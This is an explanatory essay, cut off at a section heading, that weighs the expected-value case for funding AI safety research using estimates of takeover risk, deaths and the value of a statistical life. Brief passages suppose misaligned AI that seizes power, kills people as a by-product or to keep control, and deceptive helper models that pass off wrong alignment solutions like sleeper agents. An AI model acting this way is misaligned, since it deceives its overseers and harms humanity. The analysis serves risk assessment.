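# Expected-value arguments for funding AI risk reduction when catastrophe is possible but far from certain

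## What the argument says and what it needs

Many researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think that future AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. One route is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its wishes, whether or not they kill everyone. People's estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, informally called p(doom), range from below 1 percent to above 90 percent. On moderate estimates, which run from roughly 10 to 50 percent and include some near 35 percent, catastrophe is a serious possibility but far from certain.

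Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 35 percent thinks humanity will probably avoid it, but may still want governments to spend heavily on research to prevent it. The usual argument for this view is a cost-benefit analysis based on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) illustrate the idea in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* with a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves 100 lives in expectation, so expected value theory recommends it, even though it has a 90 percent chance of saving nobody.

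Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. Without further action, an AI catastrophe has a substantial probability.
2. The loss would be vast.
3. Research can lower the probability.
4. The expected loss that the research avoids is greater than what the research costs.
5. So a government should fund the research.

The claim about expected loss and cost does not follow from the three claims above it, because research might help too little to be worth the money. The conclusion also assumes that a government should choose by expected value and that it has no better use for the funds.

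### The formula, and a warehouse

The comparison of benefit with cost fits on one line:

net benefit = (risk without the programme − risk with it) × loss − cost

Suppose losing a warehouse would cost its owner $5 million, and the owner estimates a 10 percent chance that fire will destroy it over the next twenty years. Sprinklers cost $100,000 and would lower that chance to 4 percent. The reduction of 6 percentage points saves the owner an expected $300,000 (6 percent of $5 million), or $200,000 after paying for the sprinklers. The sprinklers are a good buy even though there will most likely be no fire either way.

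Suppose an identical warehouse is full of fireworks. The chance of losing it is 35 percent, and sprinklers reduce that only to 34 percent because they do little once the stock catches fire. One percent of $5 million is $50,000, but the sprinklers cost $100,000, so the owner would lose $50,000 in expectation by installing them. Sprinklers are therefore a worse investment in the more dangerous building. In both buildings the break-even risk reduction, the smallest reduction at which benefits equal cost, is $100,000 divided by $5 million, or 2 percentage points.

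The 35 percent in the AI argument behaves in the same way: it never enters the formula by itself, only as one side of a subtraction. A participant in the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, a forum post, made this point by comparing a cut from 10 percent to 1 with a cut from 99 percent to 90. Both remove nine points, so both avoid the same expected loss. (The participant also wrote that each cut makes the expected value of the future ten times larger. That is true of the cut from 99 to 90, where a 1 percent chance of survival becomes 10 percent. Going from 10 to 1 raises the chance of survival only from 90 percent to 99.)

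If no available measure can reduce the probability of a catastrophe, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, as Parson observed in *The Big One* (2007), a review of an early book on catastrophic risk. Parson also allowed for the opposite case, where a danger is so easy to remove that doing so costs much less than the expected loss. In either case, multiplying 35 percent by everything humanity stands to lose gives the value of a programme that would abolish the risk entirely, not the amount to spend.

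### Why the level still matters

A programme cannot reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the risk itself. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can expect even perfect research to reduce it by at most 0.1 percentage points. For someone who puts it at 35 percent, the maximum reduction is 350 times as large. The real maximum is probably lower, since some risk would remain however much anyone spent. The mitigable share is the fraction of the risk that spending could remove. If it is one half, spending could reduce a 35 percent risk by at most 17.5 percentage points.

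The level of risk may also affect how many percentage points a given sum can remove. Analysts often assume that a given sum cuts a risk by a fixed proportion, so it removes more points from a larger risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assumed that $250 billion would cut the risk of a biological extinction event by 1 percent of its existing level. Their highest estimate of that risk was about 2 percent per century, which makes the cut 0.02 percentage points. The same proportional cut to a 35 percent risk would be 0.35 points. The economist Charles Jones makes a similar assumption in his model of AI spending.

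It is hard to know whether that assumption suits AI. The risk may be high because people have neglected it, like oily rags left beside a boiler, and then the first efforts to reduce it would achieve a great deal. Or it may be high because the problem is difficult, as with the fireworks, and then a high estimate is some reason to expect little from research.

In the same forum discussion, someone who works on prioritisation objected that credible estimates of the level of risk would be worth more than billions of dollars of risk reduction, because companies and governments need them to decide how much accident risk to accept in a race for advanced AI. That seems right, but deciding how much research to fund is different. Declining to build a dangerous system removes nearly all the risk it would bring, so the reduction almost equals the level, while the reduction from funding research can be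 much smaller than the level.

Members of the public seem to apply a threshold to the probability of catastrophe. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans and 143 Chinese respondents how probable human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5 and 15 percent. Of the Americans, 92 percent thought that humanity could do something to reduce the risk, so a belief that nothing can be done does not explain the high threshold. The answers do not contradict the expected-value argument, because being society's top priority is a much stricter standard than being worth the money. But they suggest that the argument will not automatically persuade people. In a separate experiment, ten to fifteen minutes of training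 in expected-value reasoning changed neither the probability that participants required nor the priority they gave to extinction.

### Tiny, moderate and near-certain risks

Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. What they have worked out, according to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, is the probability of disaster given that their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

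P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance if it does, the total probability of disaster is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. An expected-value argument that starts from a tiny probability therefore depends largely on how often experts get things wrong. It also invites the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that such reasoning would justify any expense if the promised prize or threatened loss were large enough, however improbable it was.

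Moderate estimates change less when we allow for errors in the reasoning behind them. In Ord and colleagues' example, allowing for error moves a 10 percent risk to 10.001 percent. Forecasts about AI presumably deserve less trust than calculations in physics, so a harsher test is fair. If the 35 percent estimate has an even chance of resting on bad reasoning, and the true risk in that case is 2 percent, the combined figure is 18.5 percent, which is about half the original and still moderate.

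The philosopher Huw Price thinks that Pascal's mugging has no real bearing on the AI debate, because the probabilities under discussion are "very far from tiny". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. A 35 percent risk is 3.5 million times that. This is a strong reason to take the danger seriously, and it supports the premises about probability and loss, but not the premise that research would help.

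Allowing for error lowers a near-certain estimate of catastrophe. If a 99 percent forecast has a one in ten chance of being flawed, and the risk is 30 percent if it is, the overall risk is about 92 percent. The case for research can easily be at its weakest when catastrophe seems almost certain. People who hold that view often do so because they doubt that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, will succeed in time. They then have little reason to expect much from more of it, and may prefer a halt to the development of the most capable systems. They would also expect to lose less from a halt, since they think the benefits of such systems would almost certainly never arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation known for its pessimism about AI, had worked on alignment since well before the current boom. In January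 2024 it made policy and communications its top focus, which it considered the most promising way to serve its mission (MIRI, 2024).

### From asteroids to AI

Parson was reviewing *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), by the American judge and law professor Richard Posner. The book covers asteroid impacts, a hypothetical particle-accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat.

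Posner's main method was to work out the probability of catastrophe that current spending implies. He divided what society spends each year to avoid a catastrophe by the loss if it happened, which gives the yearly probability at which that spending would make sense. If the best estimate of the true probability is much higher, society should spend more. At the time, the United States spent about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat. Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubled to allow for future lives, at a deliberately low $50,000 each. The implied probability was around one in 100 million a year, close to real estimates for an impact of that size, so the spending looked about right. He then considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, valuing each life at $2 million this time. The implied probability was about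 one in 800 million, while the estimated probability was one in 250,000, so Posner concluded that the spending was too low.

The method comes from a rule in American negligence law. In a case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people should be liable when they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. Parson pointed out that Posner's version compares total spending with total expected loss, which gives the right budget only if each 1 percent of extra spending cuts the probability by 1 percent. If it cuts the probability by only a tenth of 1 percent, the best budget is a tenth of the expected loss. Posner did not account for how the probability would respond to spending. This matters less for his purposes, because he used the method only to compare numbers orders of magnitude apart, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI research has to account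 for it.

The cost of protection and the expected loss must also cover the same period. A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills 2,500 a year on average, and *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006) compares the yearly cost of protection with that figure.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an extinction-level asteroid impact, counting the value of all future human lives. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, call this the long-run argument. Including future lives makes the estimated loss enormously larger, but taxpayers would have to accept a contested view about people who do not yet exist. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, replied that the case for spending does not depend on that view, because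 standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites Posner and Matheny as forerunners and applies their reasoning to AI. Jones, who does not think catastrophe is nearly certain, told Gilson (2026) in an interview that people don't have to put the probability at 90 percent to want to act, and that even 1 percent would justify economically large measures. But in about a third of the scenarios he simulated, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was negligible or the spending would not work.

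Governments have not so far acted as this argument recommends. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) calculated that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the benchmark she drew from Jones. She suggests that the public may not understand small probabilities, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Countries can also free-ride on one another's efforts. None of this refutes an argument about what governments ought to do, though free-riding raises the question of whose losses a single government should count.

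### A government with $100 billion to spend

Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend $100 billion over ten years on AI safety research. The money would fund work on alignment, tests for dangerous abilities and methods of controlling AI systems that misbehave, but not a halt to AI development. Advisers put the risk of catastrophe without the programme at 35 percent. At $10 billion a year, the programme is very large for a research budget but small for a rich economy. Gilson reports that 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, so the programme would cost the United States about 0.03 percent of GDP.

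The break-even risk reduction is $100 billion divided by the loss. Using Posner's $600 trillion as a stand-in for the loss, it is one sixtieth of a percentage point, so the programme would pay for itself by lowering the risk from 35 percent to about 34.98 percent. The arithmetic does not show that research would achieve even that small a reduction.

Before deciding, the government has to specify which catastrophe it means and by what date, and choose whose probability estimate to use. To judge whether $100 billion is too much or too little, it then has to value the loss and estimate how much research would lower the risk. It also has to compare AI risk with climate change and other dangers that compete for the same money. Finally, it has to decide whether expected value is a sound rule for this kind of choice, and whether research is the right thing to fund.

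## Stating the probability: of what, by when, and on whose word

The advisers' figure of 35 percent is realistic in that several well-known people and groups have given similar estimates. But they were answering different questions, and a government that confuses their answers could misjudge the danger by a factor of four.

### Estimates near 35 percent

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander listed estimates from people who worry about AI, introducing them as a disagreement about human extinction. They ranged from 2 percent, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, to more than 90 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster, was at 35 percent. But in a separate review, Lifland gave 35 to 40 percent as his probability of any existential catastrophe caused by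 AI, which could leave many people alive but permanently powerless.

Alexander's own estimate was about 33 percent. He expects a period in which AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment but not yet able to kill everyone, so people can use them to prepare for the more dangerous systems that follow. Pessimists reply that some of these helpers may be like sleeper agents, behaving well while handing over convincing but wrong solutions. Alexander thinks the optimistic story is more likely, but not by enough to feel safe.

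Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, began *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with p(doom), which Greenblatt said depends on the definition. He put the probability of takeover by misaligned AI systems at about 35 percent, with no deadline. He put the probability of anything going catastrophically wrong in the course of AI development at about 50 percent, which includes the 35 percent as well as outcomes such as power grabs by people who then do terrible things with the world. The 35 percent figure fits the government's programme better, because alignment research may do little to stop a dictator whose AI systems are perfectly obedient.

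Shlegeris also puts the probability of AI takeover at about 35 percent, but within the next ten years. This is a stronger claim than 35 percent with no deadline, because any risk after those ten years would add to the total.

In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly, the mean was 34 percent and the median 25. Half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent; the lowest was 5 and the highest 95. The question did not mention AI, so an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would count too. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One would not count a future without humans like today's if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence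 on it. Another put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad.

### From takeover to deaths

Estimates of takeover do not tell a government how many people would die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction within 300 years, and that about half of the people now living would die in expectation. Combined with his 35 percent for takeover, this gives:

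probability of extinction = 35% × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%

expected share of humanity killed = 35% × 50% = 17.5%

The second result is an average over very different futures, including the 65 percent of cases in which no takeover happens. It does not mean anyone expects about a sixth of humanity to die.

Greenblatt argues that AI systems that held all the power and had no wish to keep humans alive would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. But even a slight motive to spare people might be enough to prevent this, because sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. He thinks such a motive is about 85 percent likely, though it could still fail to protect people if the systems were impatient or were racing one another. Allowing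 for this and a few smaller factors, he puts the chance that a takeover leads to extinction through industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds about 4 percent for systems that actively want to kill humans and about 5 percent for the takeover itself, since killing people could make it easier to seize or keep power, for a total of roughly 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, which adds another 25 points or so and brings expected deaths to about half of all people.

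Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and others get different numbers. A reader who replied to the notes saw at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that the systems would care even a little. Another critic expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone, and puts expected deaths from a takeover at about 89 percent of humanity. With a 35 percent chance of takeover, overall expected deaths would be 31 percent of humanity.

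Greenblatt thinks such moderate disagreements should not change what people do, because humanity would still lose control of its future in a takeover that spared everyone. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the long run. A finance ministry that counts deaths has more reason to care about the difference, since going from 17.5 to 31 percent nearly doubles its estimated loss.

One person's answers can differ just as much. Alexander listed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at the AI company OpenAI, at 10 to 20 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), whose named estimates run from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, lists him at 46 percent. The higher figure is for a broader outcome, that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he gives a 22 percent probability to AI takeover and a 20 percent probability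 to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

### Deadlines and conditions

People can easily lose a probability's deadline when they restate it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered the uproar that September when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but then restated his estimate as a chance of more than 10 percent by 2030, which is about four years away instead of ten.

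Estimates with different deadlines can be put on a common footing by means of the hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month or year if it has not happened already. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, uses the standard conversion. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard H corresponds to a probability P by

P = 1 − e^(−H), or equivalently H = −ln(1 − P)

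A 35 percent probability of catastrophe can mean about a one in three chance during the government's ten-year programme, or about one in seventeen, depending on the period it covers. The probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.43. Spread evenly over the ten years, that is a risk of about 4 percent a year. Spread evenly from now to 2100, it is about 0.6 percent a year, or 6 percent over the programme.

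In reality, the danger would not be spread evenly over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attributes part of the hazard to each advance to a stronger and less familiar system. That part depends on how far capabilities move, not on how fast. Someone who expects the most dangerous advances soon should therefore assign most of their long-run risk estimate to the early years. The median attendee at the February summit gave a 50 percent chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs that existed in 2025. On that view, much of the risk before 2100 would fall during the programme or shortly after it.

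Some published probabilities apply only if something else happens first. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a 75 percent chance of irreversible loss of control during a full-speed takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in AI capabilities that nobody slows down. If such a takeoff had a 40 percent chance, and the risk were 10 percent without one, the overall risk would be 36 percent (40 percent of 75, plus 60 percent of 10). Two people may therefore agree even if one says 75 percent, assuming a takeoff, and the other gives the overall risk as 36 percent.

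### Forecasters and AI researchers

People outside the AI safety community usually give lower figures. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) in May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts this at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 5 and 10 percent.

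Averaging the two scenarios requires a probability for each, and the panel's earlier answers do not provide one. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. Critics pointed out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that the experts had actually predicted what share of panellists would, in 2030, say that scenario best matched reality, and the institute corrected its wording. Whatever the weights, the combined figure for 2100 should lie between 2 and 10 percent.

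The panel's definition of catastrophe excludes a takeover that kills few people but includes a disaster that kills an eighth of humanity and leaves the rest to recover. This difference in definition does not explain the whole gap with Greenblatt. If takeovers kill half of humanity on average, at least 44 percent of them must kill more than a tenth. With a smaller share, the average would be below half even if those takeovers killed everyone and the others each killed a tenth. A 35 percent chance of takeover then implies at least a 15 percent chance of mass death. That exceeds the panel's figure even for rapid progress, although some of the deaths in Greenblatt's estimate might be too spread out to meet the panel's five-year limit.

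An earlier tournament, in 2022, used the same threshold. The median expert gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent for experts and 0.4 percent for superforecasters.

The probabilities are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered 24 kinds of AI risk, and thought 18 of them had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A $100 billion loss is comparable to the cost of the government's entire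 research programme, and far smaller than the catastrophe that Posner valued at $600 trillion.

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median probability that future AI advances would cause this was 5 percent, whether or not the question added "within the next 100 years". The median was 10 percent for the third version, which asked about human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad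 as extinction. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results a year later.

These answers are three years old, and the respondents' expectations about AI were already changing quickly. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060, and by 2023 they had moved that date to 2047.

### Selection, wording and averages

The choice of respondents can change the answer enormously. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question as the AI Impacts survey, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). They had changed the wording slightly and offered bands instead of a blank space, and more than two years had passed since the survey. But the main reason for the difference is probably that people who go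 to an evening event about AI catastrophe already take it seriously.

The same goes for the summit. The people who make a career of preventing catastrophe are those who think it is likely, and one attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, then polled them on those ideas. This does not show that the summit's answers are too high, because specialists in any danger are a selected group who have also thought about it more than other people.

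Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, examined whether worried researchers had inflated the AI Impacts results in the same way. About 15 percent of the people she and her colleagues contacted took part. The invitation did not mention risk, respondents were paid, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5 percent, so enthusiasts for AI safety are not the reason for that figure. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

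Wording is a bigger problem for the survey. The median probability was higher when the question asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment through loss of control than when it asked about AI causing them in any way, though the first cannot be more probable because the second includes it. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Grace also discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament. They told some respondents about rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Those respondents gave answers nearly a million times lower than others did. Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5 percent mean anything so small, because someone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally write 0 or 1. That seems right, but the experiment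 is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

AI researchers may hardly mention extinction when asked an open question about their worries. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI. In its own summary, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers no. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can put extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

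A group's answers also have to be combined into one number. Suppose five advisers say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 90 percent. The median is 5 percent and the mean is nearly 22. If the government considers each adviser equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because the loss multiplied by the mean probability equals the average of the five expected losses. The median is a better guide to what a typical adviser thinks, and one careless or extreme answer hardly affects it. Among the AI researchers who answered the first version of the question, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

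Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the same question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, so their similarity should not be treated as agreement among a new group of experts.

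### Carlsmith's six steps

An analyst can break the catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results to get an overall probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report first released in 2021. Lifland reviewed the report and gave his own estimates.

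| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the effects of gaining power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 90% |
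| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 80% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** | **about 30%** |

Laying out the steps shows where Carlsmith and Lifland disagree. They gave the same probability that such systems would be feasible by 2070. Most of the sixfold gap between their overall estimates comes from their answers on how difficult alignment is and whether humanity could stop systems that had begun to seek power. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10 percent. Recent progress in AI has most directly affected the first step, feasibility by 2070. If that were certain, Carlsmith's original answers to the other five steps would give about 8 percent and Lifland's about 46 percent.

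Lifland complained that the method pushes estimates down because it leads readers to ask how a particular set of AI systems might disempower humanity, when safety requires that nobody ever deploy such systems. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent. Carlsmith's steps allow for this in principle, but Lifland thinks it is hard to properly account for the number of developers when estimating the probability of each step.

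Lifland also repeated a point made by Nate Soares of MIRI, that people hesitate to give very high probabilities because it feels overconfident. Over six steps, that hesitation can greatly lower the overall estimate, since six answers of 90 percent multiply to 53 percent and six answers of 80 percent to only 26 percent. Lifland suggested reasoning from the outcomes humanity wants to reach, as a board game player thinks about winning positions.

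Carlsmith replied that asking how likely humanity is to reach a very good future would bring in too many other factors, including human misuse of well-behaved AI and dangers unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys AI systems that disempower humanity. A government should probably make both kinds of estimate and look into any large difference between them. The six steps also leave out catastrophes that happen in other ways, which is why Lifland's total for all existential catastrophes caused by AI was higher than his 30 percent.

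### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Shendruk objects that p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can estimate a risk from the record of similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. If there is no such record, a well-tested theory may help, as with asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophe has neither, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements presented as numbers. Good results on ordinary forecasting questions do not show that a forecaster's judgement is reliable here, because no one has a track record of predicting events like human extinction.

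Much of this is correct. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) did try to use the historical record, by collecting sets of past events that an AI takeover might resemble. The exercise made AI control of the world look much likelier than human extinction, which fits the gap between Greenblatt's two figures. But Freitas Groff acknowledged that it required subjective judgements, including which events to compare. Discussion does not reliably settle the matter either. The organisers of the 2022 tournament encouraged participants to persuade one another, but experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe still differed by a factor of six at the end.

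What a government should do about this is less clear. In 2023 Alexander named the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that things will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. If astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching, not knowing what it would do would be no comfort. Grace argues that every decision about AI, including a decision to do nothing, is a bet on some guess about the future. She would rather rely on the stated guesses of many informed people than on the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

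Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy, since they do not conclude that AI is safe. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Their argument is strongest against severe restrictions, which place heavy burdens on people who may reasonably reject the estimate used to justify them. A research programme costing a rich country a few hundredths of a percent of GDP would burden those people less, though their taxes would still help fund it.

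How much the unreliability matters also depends on how precisely the government needs to know the probability. On Posner's valuation of the loss, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by one sixtieth of a percentage point, which is one part in 2,100 of a 35 percent risk. The researcher Ben Garfinkel put existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.4 percent, so on his estimate the programme would have to remove one part in 24. That is much more demanding, but hardly absurd, and Garfinkel himself thinks that major efforts to understand and reduce the risk are justified. The government therefore does not need to know whether the true figure is 35 percent or 20, but it does need to take the low estimates seriously, because if they are right the programme has to remove a much larger share of the risk to pay for itself.

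### Writing down a usable range

To be useful to a government, a probability should come with the outcome, the deadline and the forecaster's assumptions about policy. People most often omit the policy assumptions. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave lower figures because they expected early accidents to lead to protective rules. Similarly, a forecaster who expects governments to fund a great deal of safety research may already have lowered their estimate for that reason. Using that estimate as the risk without the research programme would count the effect of the research twice.

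For the running example, the advisers could write: "If the government does not fund this programme, and other governments and companies continue with their present plans, there is a 2 to 35 percent chance that misaligned AI systems will take control of humanity before 2100." They should add the date of the estimate, since estimates from 2023 are already old.

The top of that range is Greenblatt's figure, assuming any takeover would happen this century. The bottom is the expert panel's 2 percent for slow AI progress, which is a rough substitute because the panel estimated mass death, not takeover. A middle value of 10 percent matches the AI researchers' median for the question about loss of control, the closest of the three to takeover. Some informed people's estimates fall below or above this range, and the advisers could add a row for 50 percent or more.

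The table converts each value into deaths and extinction. It uses Greenblatt's figures and, for comparison, a more pessimistic assumption that 90 percent of takeovers end in extinction.

| Probability of takeover | Extinction, if 25% of takeovers cause it | Extinction, if 90% do | Expected share of humanity killed, if half die in the average takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 9% | 5% |
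| 35% | 8.75% | 31.5% | 17.5% |

A government that gave the three rows equal weight would put the overall probability of takeover at about 16 percent. It should still keep the rows separate, because research may achieve more in some cases than in others. If the risk is 2 percent because alignment turns out to be easy, for example, extra research would add little to what companies will do anyway. The advisers can keep 35 percent as their main estimate, provided they repeat the calculation at 10 and 2 percent and tell ministers if the answer changes.

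## Putting a value on what would be lost

When American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, they value each life at about two hundred times Posner's $50,000. They base that figure on what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves.

### The value of a statistical life

Robinson, Baxter and Raich (2021), in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation and Changes in Real Income*, explain the arithmetic for the US health department. Suppose the average person would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would together pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore

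$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

Robinson and colleagues point out that people often misread the term "value of a statistical life." The $10 million is the total price of many small reductions in risk that together would be expected to prevent one death, not what the government would pay to rescue somebody from certain death.

Agencies once valued a death at the victim's lost earnings, which left out most of what a life is worth to the person and their family. Economists now ask people what they would pay for safety, or study what they do pay. The most widely cited studies look at wages, because employers have to pay workers extra to take dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) draws on 15 wage studies that used a full count of fatal accidents at work. The department discarded six, two of them because their results ($21.65 million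 and $36.17 million) were implausibly high, and averaged the other nine to get about $9.1 million per life in 2012 prices. Prices and incomes have risen since, and the current version of *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in effect since March 2026, uses $14.2 million for 2025. Jones's round figure of $10 million is therefore slightly cautious.

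American agencies have had to estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1981, and for rules on air pollution the deaths avoided often make up much of the benefit. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* gives the example of a recent standard for fine particles. The Environmental Protection Agency expected it to prevent at least 2,000 deaths in 2032, with total benefits of over $22 billion that year and costs of about $590 million.

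In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency considered its past valuations too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). Robinson objects that leaving out an uncertain benefit gives the false impression that it is zero. Leaving out the benefits of AI safety research, which are far more uncertain, would give the same false impression.

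### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

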